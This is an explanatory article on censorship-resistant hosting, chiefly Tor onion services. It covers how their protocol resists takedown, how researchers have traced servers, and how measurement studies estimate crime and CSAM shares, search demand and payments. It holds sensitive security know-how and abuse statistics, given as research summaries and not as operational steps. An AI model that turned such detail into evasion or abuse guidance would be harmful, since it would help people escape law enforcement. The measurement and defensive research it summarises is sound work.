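# What Censorship-Resistant Hosting Is Used For, and What That Implies for Open AI Networks

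## What is censorship-resistant hosting, and how does it work?

Censorship-resistant hosting is any way of publishing online that is designed so that no single party can remove the content. An ordinary website depends on a registrar that rents out its name, a hosting firm that runs the computer it sits on, and often a payment processor and a search engine. Each of these is a chokepoint, meaning a party or component that a service depends on and that can refuse to serve it. Anyone who wants a takedown (the removal of a site, file or service by police, a court, a host or a platform) contacts one of them. Censorship-resistant systems try to work without chokepoints.

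The best data on how people use such hosting, and on whether anything has curbed its abuse, come from Tor. Tor is a network of relays, computers that volunteers set up to forward other people's traffic. It passes traffic through several relays so that no single relay can identify both the user and what they are requesting. *Tor is Powered by you* (arturom, 2026), a fundraising post on the Tor Project's blog, reports an average of more than 4 million users at any given moment from January to September 2026. Tor also lets people run servers that visitors can reach only through the network. Such servers have been online for about two decades, and there is a long record of them because researchers have crawled them and police have closed many.

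That record is now relevant to AI. A company that runs a chatbot can ban a user or withdraw a model, but nobody can do either once strangers around the world hold copies of the model and run it for each other. Developers have begun to build networks that work roughly this way. The evidence on how people misuse them is recent and limited. Researchers have much more evidence about Tor, going back further, but it concerns websites, and how much of it applies to AI networks depends on how they work.

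### An onion service, step by step

An onion service, or onion site, is a server that visitors can reach only through Tor, which hides the server's location from them. Older texts call it a hidden service. The Tor Project, the US nonprofit that maintains the software, explains the protocol using the example of a newspaper that wants to receive anonymous tips.

On the ordinary web, the newspaper would rent a name that led to an IP address, the number that identifies a computer's connection to the internet, and the IP address would lead to a hosting firm. An onion service needs no rented name, and its address doesn't lead to an IP address or a hosting firm. The newspaper's software generates a private key and a public key, and anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private one. According to the Tor Project's *Protocol overview*, part of its technical specification, the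 software makes the address by encoding the whole public key, a version number and a checksum as 56 characters and adding ".onion". No registrar issued the address, so no registrar can revoke it, but it is hard to remember. Addresses are also free, so an operator can generate a thousand of them and put a mirror (a copy, or near copy, of the site) at each.

Next the server picks three relays as introduction points, where visitors can first contact it. It connects to each through a circuit, a path of three relays in which every relay sees only its immediate neighbours. An introduction point therefore knows the last relay in the circuit but not where the circuit starts. It also doesn't see the newspaper's address, because the server makes a new short-term key for each introduction point. A relay operator who already had the address could look up the service and recognise their own relay, but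 this wouldn't help them locate the server. An early Tor design note, *How to make rendezvous points work*, gives censorship resistance as the purpose of this arrangement. It also explains that introduction points never serve the files themselves because a volunteer whose relay handed out Nazi propaganda in France would be exposed to complaints.

The newspaper must now tell visitors which introduction points to use. Its server writes a short document called a descriptor, signs it, and uploads it over another anonymous circuit to some of Tor's directory relays, which together work as a lookup table split across many machines. Tor Project's *Deriving blinded keys and subcredentials* specifies which relays get it. Leaving out some fixed labels, the rule places both descriptors and relays on a ring of numbers using a hash function $H$, which turns any input into a number that looks random:

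$$\text{copy}_r = H(\text{day key},\ r,\ \text{day}) \qquad \text{relay}_i = H(\text{identity}_i,\ \text{random value},\ \text{day})$$

By default there are two copies, $r = 1$ and $r = 2$, and each goes to the next four relays on the ring, so eight relays hold the descriptor. The day key is a temporary public key that only someone who knows the onion address can derive. The random value changes daily and is generated jointly by Tor's directory authorities, the small group of servers that vote on the official list of relays. To suppress the newspaper, a censor would have to control or disable the relays that hold its descriptor, and start again the next day. The censor cannot work out far in advance which relays those will be.

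As *Anomalous keys in Tor relays* (2017) sets out, Tor's older onion service protocol used a formula with no random value to choose where to store each descriptor, so anyone who knew a service's address could compute where its descriptor would be on any future date. Directory relays also learned which onion services existed, which gave adversaries a reason to run such relays. Today the server encrypts the descriptor with a key derived from the address, so a directory relay without the address cannot read it.

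Descriptors expire after three hours, and the server republishes them at random intervals of one to two hours, so the network keeps no archive. If the newspaper's machine goes offline, its address stops working the same day.

To visit the site, a source gets the onion address from the newspaper's public website or from a friend. The source's software fetches the descriptor through Tor and checks its signature against the key in the address, so a forged descriptor fails. The software then picks a relay as the rendezvous point and gives it a one-time secret. It sends the newspaper's server a partly encrypted request through an introduction point, identifying the relay and including the secret. The server builds its own circuit to the rendezvous point and presents the secret. The resulting connection runs through six relays, three chosen by each side. The rendezvous point passes encrypted messages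 back and forth without knowing who is at either end.

The newspaper's server is still a physical machine, perhaps rented from a firm that would quickly shut it down if a court asked. But no relay along the route can identify the machine, and the Tor Project says that it cannot discover an onion site's owner or location either. When a server's location is public, seizing it is routine police work, even across borders. CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider’s Server at US Request* reports one such case, against the provider Autistici/Inventati.

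The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs a crawler to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and sends removal notices to hosts, disputes that the Tor Project is powerless. In *CSAM distribution on Tor is not inevitable*, its director of technology points out that only the Tor Project could receive notices for onion sites, and argues that the project has intervened before when the network itself was under threat. KABA's *How I got over 300 Tor exit nodes removed* (2026) describes one such intervention. In October 2026, attackers used 333 hijacked relays, about a tenth of those that connect Tor to the ordinary web, to intercept logins. Two days after the interception started, the relays carried a flag that stopped users' software from sending traffic out through them.

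Flagging a relay is easier than removing a site, though, because the directory authorities publish a list of relays and nobody has a list of onion services. Still, anyone who knows an address can derive its day key, so directory relays could in principle carry a blocklist of known addresses and refuse their descriptors. Nearly all directory relays would have to cooperate, because descriptors move to different relays every day, and a blocked operator could generate a new address in seconds, though they would then have to tell visitors about it. "Cannot" therefore seems too strong for addresses that somebody has already reported, but about right for finding the server or for blocking sites nobody has reported.

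### Hiding the reader, hiding the publisher

Tor offers two kinds of anonymity, which discussions of the "dark web" tend to conflate. Tor Browser makes the reader anonymous. It sends a request for an ordinary website through three relays, and only the last of them, the exit relay, is visible to the website. The website gets no protection, because users can easily discover its IP address, as Karunanayake, AlSabah and Ahmed (2024) note in *Examining the Rat in the Tunnel*, and every takedown method that worked before still works. Onion services make the publisher anonymous too, and only they count as censorship-resistant hosting.

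The distinction also affects which volunteers get blamed for traffic. Exit relays pass traffic to the open internet, so they look like its source. *The Tor Challenge*, a guide from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), warns that police have mistaken exit operators for the people behind the traffic. The relay operator Nothing to hide (2026) reports that it receives daily messages about traffic on its networks. Traffic to an onion service never leaves Tor, so no exit relay handles it.

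A publisher can also use an onion service without hiding. EFF set up onion addresses for its well-known website after signs that somebody might be censoring some of its resources, to give readers more privacy and a second way to reach the site. Many onion services are not websites. *Temporary increase in number of Tor addresses* (2026) reports that about 16,000 computers on the Bitcoin network are typically reachable at onion addresses. In early May 2026 the number rose to about 33,000 within days and then fell back abruptly. Jumps like this can affect total counts of onion addresses.

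The publisher's protection is the weaker of the two. DW, the German broadcaster, interviewed two experts about police attempts to trace people through Tor. One of them, Matthias Marx, had seen secret documents from an investigation. He said the known successes involved onion services and messengers built on them, and that they were few and took much effort. Both experts thought police could hardly identify someone who only browses. The same reporting prompted the Tor Project (2024) to tell its community that a journalist claimed to have evidence that German police had located onion services in several cases.

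An onion service is easier to trace than its readers because it has to stay on and answer whoever connects, while a reader connects only when they like. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services (Extended Version)*, exploited this using crude records that internet providers already keep, which count packets per minute from a sample of one in a thousand. In their simplest attack, they downloaded from a target onion service in a deliberate rhythm and looked for that rhythm in the traffic of machines that connect to Tor. In a variant, they sent only introduction requests. In another, they sent no traffic and watched the difficulty of the puzzles that Tor sets visitors when a service is under heavy load. That difficulty is public and rises and falls with the load. They attacked only their own servers. The method requires seeing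 traffic on the scale of an internet provider, so states and large networks are more able to use it than private enemies.

### Copying instead of hiding

Other systems resist removal by copying the content rather than hiding the server. In BitTorrent, people who download a file also upload pieces of it to others. Participants can see each other's IP addresses, but suing one of them doesn't stop the rest from sharing the file. The file stays available as long as the people online hold all of its pieces between them. IPFS similarly names each file by a hash of its contents, so any computer with a copy can supply it and the reader can verify it. At least one computer must keep storing the file. Many readers use gateways, which are ordinary websites that fetch IPFS files for them, and a gateway can refuse to fetch a file.

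Hyphanet (formerly Freenet) combines hiding with copying. It cuts files into encrypted blocks and spreads them across volunteers' disks, so volunteers cannot easily tell what they are storing. Unlike with an onion service, the publisher can go offline permanently after uploading. However, enough volunteers must stay online, and blocks that nobody requests eventually disappear from the network. Data on a blockchain lasts longest because every full copy of the ledger includes it, and anyone can see it. Storage there is so expensive that people mostly write short texts or links, and a link stops being useful if the content it points to disappears.

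Bulletproof hosting is commercial hosting that relies on ignoring complaints and takedown requests, not on a special protocol. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reported in October that one such firm, Virtualine, had received almost a fifth of the illicit payments that researchers tracked in this trade in 2026. *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (US Department of Justice, 2026) quotes the firm's boast of having "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists". It also describes a protection plan under which Virtualine would respond to an official police request about a customer by moving that customer's server to an unconnected shell company and switching it back on. The content sits on an ordinary server at a visible address, so keeping it online depends on the firm keeping its suppliers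 and income. On the day US authorities announced that they had seized the domain name of Virtualine's storefront, they also wrote that the firm was still hosting a site where customers of a criminal forum bought explicit images, so the seizure had not, by then, taken its customers offline.

### The chokepoints that remain

Tor depends on its relays, which can be disrupted. In November 2026, a flood of connections overwhelmed relays across the network and affected most relay operators, according to the Tor Project's *Security Release 0.4.9.17* (2026). The release included an urgent defence, and the Tor Project promised more. Relays also differ in capacity. The directory authorities give each relay a weight, and users' software chooses relays with higher weights more often, so high-capacity relays carry a disproportionate share of traffic (Wang et al., 2026).

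| Chokepoint | What the site needs from it | What pressure there can achieve | How a site gets around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Holds the private key and keeps the site running | Arrest; Tor Project itself lists stings and writing-style analysis as effective | A partner with the key carries on at the same address |
| Server | Must stay on and republish the descriptor | Seizure takes the site offline; Lee and colleagues show one way to find it | A backup and the key restore it elsewhere |
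| Directory | Stores the descriptor and lists the relays | Could refuse addresses on a blocklist | A new address, at no cost |
| Search engine | Helps strangers find an address nobody can guess | Can drop the site from its results | Link lists, forums, word of mouth |
| Payment | Brings in income, if the site sells anything | Investigators can trace payments; exchanges can freeze them | Other currencies, or charging nothing |
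| User's device | Runs Tor and displays the content | Police can seize or bug it; a network can block Tor | Other users notice nothing |

Sites depend on these to very different degrees. A page of political leaflets needs only a server and someone to share its address. A darknet market is an online marketplace on an anonymity network that deals mostly in illegal goods and usually takes cryptocurrency. It needs everything in the table, and its buyers and sellers must also trust that it will still be there next week. Closing one may only cause displacement, the movement of sellers, buyers or users to another service, so the number of closed sites is a poor measure of success.

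An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on sufficient hardware. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that somebody has altered or trained so that it rarely refuses requests. Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer or an image. An open AI network, a term unrelated to the company OpenAI, is a system in which many independent operators distribute or run AI models and no single party can shut it down. Distributing a model means sharing its weights, which are files that BitTorrent can keep available as long as a few people share them. Inference is a service, more like an onion site, because a machine has to stay on and answer each request. For a large model, that machine is expensive.

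## What do onion sites and similar hosts contain?

Nobody has a list of onion services, so researchers have to find the addresses before they can study the contents. Estimates of the crime-related share of sites range from 38% to 74%, and both figures come from the same study. The estimates differ mostly because of how researchers searched and whether they counted copies.

### The closest thing to a full count

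Biryukov, Pustogarov and colleagues, in *Content and popularity analysis of Tor hidden services*, came closest to counting everything. In February 2013 they used 58 rented servers to exploit a flaw in Tor's old protocol and collect 39,824 onion addresses. Ten days later they began testing what kinds of connection each address accepted. By then 24,511 still had a current descriptor. More than half of those were computers infected, probably without their owners' knowledge, with Skynet, malware that adds machines to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that a criminal controls remotely. Web servers made up about 22%.

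Two months later the same researchers looked at the websites. They excluded near-empty pages, error messages, sites that weren't in English, and 805 sites that showed only the default page of a free hosting service. This left 1,813 sites, fewer than 5% of the addresses they started with. They used software to sort these into 18 topics. Adult content, drugs, counterfeits and weapons together made up 44% of the sites, politics 9% and anonymity 8%.

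The 44% figure only approximates the share of criminal content. It includes 17 points of adult content, some of which may have been legal, and excludes hacking and a "services" topic in which the researchers found money laundering and killers for hire alongside escrow.

Nobody can repeat this exercise, because Tor's developers have since closed the flaw it relied on and encrypted the descriptors. *Evaluating Onion Address Collection Methods* (Höller and Mayrhofer, 2025) describes it as the only known approach that could list every running service.

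### What crawlers find

Researchers now depend mainly on crawlers, programs that open a page, collect the onion addresses on it, and repeat the process at each of those addresses. A crawler needs starting addresses, called seeds, and can only reach sites that somebody has linked to.

The best-known figure from this kind of work comes from a 2016 essay by Daniel Moore and Thomas Rid of King's College London. According to Motherboard's *Study claims dark web sites are most commonly used for crime*, they scraped onion sites for five weeks and found 5,205 live ones. They could classify 2,723 of these and judged 1,547 illicit, which is 57% of the classified sites and 30% of all the live ones. Nobody knows how many of the unclassified sites were illicit.

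Later citations tend to omit this qualification. *Topical Shifts in the Dark Web* (Ricaldi, Allodi and colleagues, 2026) states that 57% of dark web content is associated with illicit activity, citing a 2020 article. The figure appears to be Moore and Rid's, which described 2,723 sites rather than the whole dark web.

Boshmaf, Perera and colleagues (2022), in *Dizzy*, ran a much larger crawl from April 2021 to January 2022. They trained software on 8,881 homepages they had labelled themselves, then applied it to 39,536 onion addresses. It flagged 61.7% as illicit and classed about half as marketplaces. But 75.5% of the addresses looked and read like at least one other, so these percentages count many near-copies separately. The most common template appeared at 974 addresses, all running a scam that promises to multiply any Bitcoin the visitor sends.

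The newest large dataset doesn't solve this problem, because it measures how much text deals with each topic. Ricaldi and colleagues analysed 25,065 sites, mostly forums and markets, that a company serving police forces had captured repeatedly between January 2020 and January 2026. Of the 55 topics in the English text, torrents and files had the largest share (15.7%), followed by forum reputation (13.8%) and online shopping (8.5%). Forged documents, counterfeit money and stolen payment accounts each had a little over 2%. Activity in the topic of AI-generated image and video services stayed roughly constant.

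These are shares of pages, so a forum with many pages counts for more than a one-page shop with a thousand customers. Ricaldi and colleagues also report that the median topic lasted 75 months and conclude that the ecosystem changes slowly. But their data cover only 75 months, so the median means that at least half of the topics were present from start to finish. They also discarded anything captured four times or fewer, which removes a lot of the short-lived material. The conclusion may well be right, but the length of the study and this filter account for part of it.

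### Counting copies

Mirrors can change the answer a great deal, as Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela, Pastrana Portillo and Suarez-Tangil (2025) show in *Snorkeling in dark waters*.

They took the most distinctive words from discussion titles in crime forums on the ordinary web, such as "drugs", "carding" and "hacking", and searched for them on three Tor search engines. With a few addresses found by hand, this gave them 6,816 starting addresses, of which 1,157 worked. Their crawler followed links for eight months, opening only the front page of each site, and reached 24,911 sites.

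Then they looked for mirrors. The software counted identical pages as mirrors. It scored other pairs for similarity, weighting text at 0.7 and page structure at 0.3, and counted any pair above 90% as mirrors. For pages in different languages it compared only the structure, so that a translated shop would still count as the same shop. The researchers checked several hundred matches by hand and estimated the precision at 97%.

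The study found that 20,790 of the 24,911 sites were mirrors, leaving 4,121 distinct sites. These include 113 ordinary websites that were among the seeds by mistake. About four fifths of the distinct sites had no mirror, while two had more than 1,100 each.

Software sorted the front pages into 11 categories, and the researchers treated four as crime-related: Counterfeit (stolen cards, fake IDs and fake money), Drugs, Hacking and Locked. These four contain 18,474 addresses, or 74.4% of the total. If each distinct site is counted once, they contain 1,571 of 4,121 sites, or 38.1%.

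In their introduction, Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela and colleagues describe 74.4% as the share of unique sites, and in their conclusion they give 67.33%. Neither figure fits their own breakdown. The 38.1% follows from the counts, and they use it (rounded) in their discussion.

If "crime-related" is meant literally, I would also exclude the Locked category, because it covers login pages and sites that the authorities have closed.

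That label covers 223 of the 1,571 sites, and without them the share is 32.7%. That figure is probably slightly too low, since some login pages lead to criminal forums. Crime also turns up in categories that the researchers left out of the total, such as cryptocurrency, markets and pornography. The software sorted only English pages, but the 4,121 includes sites in every language, so the share among the sites it sorted is probably somewhat higher.

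The crawl's seeds matter more than any of this. The researchers wanted to find crime, so they started from the vocabulary of crime forums, and they present the result partly as evidence that their crawler finds it. The data also end in April 2022. "About a third" therefore describes the part of Tor that someone searching for crime would have reached several years ago.

In *A Big Data Architecture for Early Identification and Categorization*, Pastor-Galindo, Sandlin and colleagues (2024) took nearly all their addresses from general onion search engines and link lists. Between November 2022 and February 2023 they found 72,045 active sites, of which only 4,390, or 6.1%, were distinct. They don't give a crime share, but the categories closest to Counterfeit, Drugs and Hacking add up to about 22% of the distinct English-language sites, compared with 32.7% in the crawl that started from crime words.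 The categories don't match perfectly, but we would expect a crawl with more general starting points to find a lower share.

Both crawls allow a before-and-after comparison for particular topics:

| Crawl | Topic | Each distinct site counted once | Every address counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela and colleagues | Counterfeit | 21.0% | 59.6% |
| | Hacking | 7.4% | 11.9% |
| | Drugs | 4.3% | 1.3% |
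| | Locked | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| Pastor-Galindo and colleagues | Sexual and violent content | 28.5% | 48.2% |
| | Repositories and search engines | 22.7% | 27.5% |
| | Carding (trade in stolen card data) | 12.0% | 9.9% |
| | Cryptocurrencies | 10.1% | 6.9% |
| | Marketplaces | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| | Media, forums and personal sites | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| | Hacking | 4.7% | 0.7% |

Counting copies raises the share of hacking sites in one crawl and lowers it in the other. It almost triples the share of counterfeit sites in the earlier crawl and slightly lowers the share of carding in the later one. There is therefore no standard correction for the older censuses. The distortion depends on who was cloning sites at the time of the crawl, and a few operators may account for much of it. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues found 14 sites with 13,946 clones between them, each gaining roughly 8 to 15 copies a day at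 nearly the same rhythm. They suspect that one actor runs them all for phishing, which uses fake pages to trick people into handing over money or passwords.

Wang, Luo and colleagues go further in *A Comprehensive and Long-term Evaluation of Tor V3 Onion Services* and treat most copies as fakes. They grouped 45,889 public onion sites by content and structure, then identified 487 "core" sites from the most popular groups. They classed 35,331 of the others as phishing sites that imitate the core sites. Some copies are surely innocent backups, which operators keep so that an attack on one onion address doesn't take the site offline. But Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela and colleagues found 1,409 mirrors with at least one Bitcoin address that differed from the original's. A thief would change the address, but so would an honest shop that generates a new one for each purchase, so the number of thefts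 is uncertain.

Whether to count copies of a site depends on the question. Every copy should count when estimating the chance that a random onion address leads to a scam. The share of distinct sites better shows what people use hidden hosting for, because otherwise one operator who makes a thousand clones with a script would count as much as a thousand people with one site each. That share still doesn't measure activity. Drug sites make up only about 4% of distinct sites in both crawls, yet a single darknet market can serve a large part of the trade.

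### Child sexual abuse material

The most careful estimate, from Nurmi, Paju and colleagues (2024) in *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users*, is that about one fifth of distinct onion sites share CSAM. Their crawlers collected text from 176,683 onion addresses between 2018 and 2023. For each year, they sampled 10,000 addresses, removed duplicate sites, and tested the rest in three ways. They searched for 404 phrases typical of CSAM sites, trained a classifier, and read the text of 1,000 randomly chosen sites. For 2023, the three methods gave estimates between 16.2% and 23.8%. Reading by hand gave 22.1%, compared with 19.5% in 2022.

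The automated methods make predictable mistakes. Phrase searches miss sites that use euphemisms, and they wrongly flag link lists that describe CSAM sites without hosting anything. All three methods rely on text, because downloading the images would be a crime. They would therefore also count a scam site that advertises abuse videos but takes the buyer's money without delivering any.

Other estimates are lower. Nurmi and colleagues cite a 2013 analysis that found CSAM on 206 of 1,171 onion services (17.6%), and a 2014 estimate that works out to 8% or 9%. Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela and colleagues identified 159 sites, just under 4% of their distinct sites. However, they looked only at sites their software had already labelled as pornography, and used keywords from just 20 known examples, so their 4% is best treated as a minimum. The estimate of one fifth deserves more weight because it is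 based partly on people reading a random sample, although that sample contains only sites a crawler could reach.

If about a fifth of distinct sites share CSAM and another 22% or so deal in stolen cards, counterfeits, drugs or hacking, then roughly two fifths of the distinct sites a crawler can reach are overtly criminal. This estimate is rough because it combines two samples, and it would be higher if it included scams among the cryptocurrency sites. Search engines and link lists make up a large part of the remainder, which also includes news sites, personal blogs and the pages of Debian, a free operating system.

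### What crawlers miss

These percentages describe a small minority of onion services. The Tor Project estimated that there were around 800,000 when Höller and Mayrhofer wrote in 2025, and Wang and colleagues estimated about 900,000 by running ten directory relays and extrapolating from the keys they received. The two crawls that removed copies each found a little over 4,000 distinct sites, or about half a percent of 800,000.

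Much of the gap comes from mirrors and from services that aren't websites, as Paju, Abdullah and Nurmi (2026) note in *Measuring onion website discovery and Tor users' interests with honeypots*. Bitcoin nodes with onion addresses would alone make up 2% of the total. Private messengers such as Cwtch and Briar also use onion services, and their users have no reason to publish the addresses.

Höller and Mayrhofer tested how much of the network researchers can find. They gathered 482,614 addresses, the largest known collection for the current protocol, from search engines, crawling, the code-sharing site GitHub and other places. They worked out the day keys for these addresses and compared them with the keys their own directory relays had received. The collection matched a little over 25% of the relays' keys, and the services with matching keys received 66% of the successful descriptor downloads.

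The addresses researchers can find account for most of the use but only about a quarter of the services. What the other three quarters do is unknown, though I think it's fair to guess that many aren't websites.

The missing services could bias the results in either direction. Höller and Mayrhofer argue that markets spread their addresses widely to attract customers while dissident groups share theirs only within small circles, so collections will contain too many markets, which would make published crime shares too high. But crawlers also miss criminal sites. Boshmaf and colleagues didn't collect anything from sites that require a login or a payment, as serious criminal forums often do. Some of the lists that researchers use as seeds also leave out the worst sites. Ahmia, a popular Tor search engine, keeps a blacklist of addresses that it refuses to show. When Höller and Mayrhofer ran Ahmia's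 crawler for 20 days without the blacklist, it found 48,745 addresses, of which 11,809, about a quarter, were blacklisted. A census that begins with Ahmia's public list therefore starts with too few of these sites.

Short-lived sites also make the network hard to measure. In *The darknet's smaller than we thought*, Owenson, Cortes and Lewman argue that earlier estimates of its size were wrong because they ignored how briefly many services exist. According to Pastor-Galindo and colleagues' summary of that work, about 30% of the observed services were never reachable and half had gone within 24 hours. A crawler that works through an old list will mostly find dead addresses. In nine earlier studies, the share that still worked ranged from 3% to 35%. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues raised that share to 90% by downloading each site soon after its address appeared somewhere.

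Boshmaf and colleagues checked their known addresses hourly and found that 47.8% were offline on any given day. Long-lasting sites are therefore more likely to appear in a census, and some criminal sites last for years. Of the 159 CSAM sites in the 2022 data, 78 were still running in December 2023 and 45 in March 2025.

### Hyphanet, IPFS, blockchains and bulletproof hosts

Evidence on other censorship-resistant hosts is much thinner. For Hyphanet, Nurmi and colleagues cite a 2022 investigation that found CSAM on 12.0% of 7,161 "freesites", the network's equivalent of onion sites. That is lower than the roughly one fifth found for Tor, but the two teams worked separately, and differences in their definitions or in how they handled copies could explain the gap.

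Research on IPFS abuse has concentrated on phishing pages, which victims open through a gateway. On blockchains the concern is malware, because criminals can store a short piece of code there, or the address of the server that an infected computer should contact. Researchers studying these attacks start from an attack and trace it back to the host, so their work shows that the abuse happens but not what fraction of the files on IPFS or the data on a blockchain is malicious. A full count is possible in principle on a public blockchain, but not on IPFS.

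Bulletproof hosts don't publish lists of their customers, so nearly everything known about what they host comes from criminal investigations and security firms that track attacks. Cases like Virtualine's identify some of the crimes that such firms support but provide little evidence about the proportion of lawful customers, because investigators have no reason to count them. Firms that advertise as Virtualine did presumably attract few people who could use an ordinary host with less trouble, but that is an inference from the business model.

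## What do visitors to onion sites look for?

The number of onion sites on a topic is a poor guide to demand for that topic, because most sites get almost no visitors. In 2013, Biryukov and colleagues found that Tor users had requested only 10% of the descriptors (the documents needed to connect) that onion services had published. Counting sites gives a page that nobody opens the same weight as a darknet market with thousands of customers.

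Researchers have measured demand more directly by counting address lookups, analysing what people type into a Tor search engine, setting up decoy sites to see who tries to log in, and tracing payments. None of these methods counts people, since Tor hides whether two visits came from the same person. A lookup may not involve a person, and payment data leaves out everything people get for free.

### Address lookups

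Relays that store descriptors can count how often software requests each one. Biryukov and colleagues did this with the relays they had rented to collect addresses, and logged just over a million requests. The five most requested addresses gave ordinary visitors an error message, yet requests kept arriving at a steady rate of about ten a second, and nearly all of them delivered data rather than asking for a page. The researchers concluded that a botnet's infected computers were reporting to their controller. Silk Road, then the best-known darknet market, came 18th with 1,175 requests in two hours, against 13,714 for the top address. Eight of the 30 most requested addresses offered adult content. The search engine DuckDuckGo came 157th, with 55 requests.

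Owen and Savage (2015), in *The Tor Dark Net*, found a very different ranking. They ran 40 relays for six months, spent a month towards the end downloading text from the sites they could reach, and classified the sites by hand. Drug sites were the largest category. Sites whose titles indicated sexual abuse, typically of children, were only 2% of the total but received more than 80% of the requests. One of them received about 168,000 requests a day, compared with about 8,000 for Silk Road and 1,200 for DuckDuckGo.

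Most of the difference between the two studies comes from what the researchers counted. Owen and Savage's percentages cover only sites they could open and classify, which leaves out the botnets. But almost all of the 40 most requested addresses that no longer existed had belonged to botnets, and the busiest drew about 679,000 requests a day, four times as many as the abuse site. One of these addresses had been third on the 2013 list, and infected computers were still requesting it about 515,000 times a day. The 2013 study also couldn't have ranked CSAM because, as Owen and Savage point out, its software had classified abuse sites as "adult".

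When Owen presented the results at a conference in December 2014, Tor's developers objected. Nick Mathewson explained in *Some thoughts on Hidden Services* that a user's software requests a descriptor only if it hasn't visited the service recently. Someone who spends hours on one site therefore makes about one request, while someone who spends a second on each of 100 sites makes about 100. To put numbers on one of his examples, ten people who each visit 40 conspiracy sites a day make 400 requests daily, while 100 people who each buy cigars twice a month make about seven. He added that bugs in older versions of Tor multiplied the requests for sites that were unreliable or offline.

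Roger Dingledine, one of Tor's founders, raised a different objection in a statement that Mathewson posted as *Tor: 80 percent of ??? percent of 1-2 percent abusive*. Nearly all the sites that had received requests were gone before Owen classified any, so the 80% may only mean that abuse sites last longer than others. Later data make this plausible, since some CSAM sites last for years while many onion services disappear within a day.

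Police also patrol abuse sites with automated tools. Owen and Savage replied that such a tool makes about one request a day, because Tor stores descriptors, so all national police forces together would add few requests. That is true only if the tool keeps running, since it loses the stored descriptors if it starts afresh each time. Still, about 117 tools would have to restart every minute to produce 168,000 requests a day for one site, which seems unlikely unless the bugs Mathewson described were multiplying the requests. *Majority of hidden Tor site requests lead to child abuse images*, an ITPro article, quotes Owen as saying "We simply don't know" what proportion of the requests came from people.

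Later writers have dropped this caution. *Unravelling the dynamics of child sexual exploitation material circulation* (Divakarmurthy, Requião da Cunha and colleagues, 2024) states that 80% of the dark web's activity is linked to such material. Owen and Savage's figure was a share of lookups, and it covered only sites that stayed online long enough for them to classify.

### Search queries

A search query is better evidence of what a person wants. Nurmi and colleagues analysed 110,133,715 search sessions on Ahmia, where a session is one user's successive queries. They found sexual phrases in 32.5% of the sessions and explicit searches for CSAM in 11.1%, or about 12.3 million. Some of these may have been automated, but many certainly came from people. When three Tor search engines showed a questionnaire to users who had searched for CSAM, 11,470 responded.

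As an estimate of the share of searchers who want CSAM, 11.1% could be too high, because somebody who searches every day is counted many times. It could also be too low, because it includes only explicit queries and because experienced users have good reason to search elsewhere. Ahmia blocks these searches and offers links to self-help programmes, while 21 of the 26 most visited Tor search engines return CSAM. About two thirds of the sessions contained no sexual phrase, and these were presumably searches for anything from drugs to news.

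### Login attempts on decoy sites

In March and April 2025, Paju and colleagues compared visitors' interests directly by building 32 fake forums, covering eight themes in English, German, Finnish and Russian. Seven themes were criminal, and the eighth, included for comparison, had no clear subject. None of the forums contained illegal material.

The researchers had Ahmia add a link to a randomly chosen decoy forum to its search results, with a neutral label that mentioned only a login page. Visitors who followed the link saw a plain page with a CAPTCHA, which few programs can solve. After solving it, they saw the forum's theme and a form for logging in or registering, which only recorded the attempt. Visitors couldn't choose a theme in advance, so each theme received nearly the same number of solved CAPTCHAs (between 2,066 and 2,196). Differences in login attempts therefore come from how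 visitors reacted to the theme.

The researchers also posted links for a day on two text-sharing sites, pastebin.com and the onion service Stronghold. These links brought 27,072 visits but only two solved CAPTCHAs, which suggests that a lookup count can include a lot of automated traffic. The other 17,054 solved CAPTCHAs and all 6,648 login or registration attempts came through Ahmia.

| Theme of the decoy | Login or registration attempts | Share of all attempts | Attempts per 100 solved CAPTCHAs |
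|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM | 2,504 | 37.7% | 116 |
| Violence | 1,361 | 20.5% | 65 |
| No clear subject | 699 | 10.5% | 33 |
| Malware | 689 | 10.4% | 31 |
| Stolen goods | 486 | 7.3% | 24 |
| Illegal firearms | 456 | 6.9% | 21 |
| Illegal drugs | 228 | 3.4% | 11 |
| Forgeries | 225 | 3.4% | 11 |

The neutral forum drew 33 attempts per 100 solved CAPTCHAs, so many visitors will try to enter a forum without knowing what it is about. Only the CSAM and violence decoys had higher rates. Malware's rate was about the same as the neutral forum's, so the experiment provides no evidence of special interest in it. The other four themes seem to have put visitors off. CSAM had the largest share of attempts in every language, between 35% and 42%.

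One visitor could make several attempts, however. The CSAM decoys recorded more attempts than solved CAPTCHAs, so some visitors tried repeatedly, as people do when a form doesn't work. If the same number of people tried the CSAM and neutral forums, those at the CSAM forum must have made three and a half times as many attempts each, on average. This is possible, but such persistence would also suggest interest.

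The sample is a bigger problem. It consists of users of one search engine who clicked on an unexplained login page, so they may be unusually curious. Paju and colleagues suggest that they are also less experienced than other users, since Ahmia filters out CSAM and experienced offenders have other ways to find it. Serious drug buyers probably already know the main markets and don't need to search. In a 2017 survey that the researchers cite, 46% of respondents had discovered onion sites through search engines such as Ahmia, so many users find sites by other means. All seven themed decoys were also about crime, so the experiment could not show whether a decoy newsroom or privacy forum would have attracted more people than most of them.

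### Payments

*Quantifying Dark Web Shops' Illicit Revenue* (Oosthoek, van Staalduinen and Smaragdakis, 2023) estimated the income of shops that a single criminal or small group runs. Sexual abuse was the highest-earning category in 2021, at about $94 million according to Paju and colleagues' summary. The estimate excludes the large markets, where many vendors sell side by side.

Drugs are far ahead once those markets are included. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that darknet markets and drug vendors received nearly $2.6 billion in 2025, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Slightly over $2.5 billion of the year's payments went to drug-related addresses, about 27 times the 2021 figure for sexual abuse.

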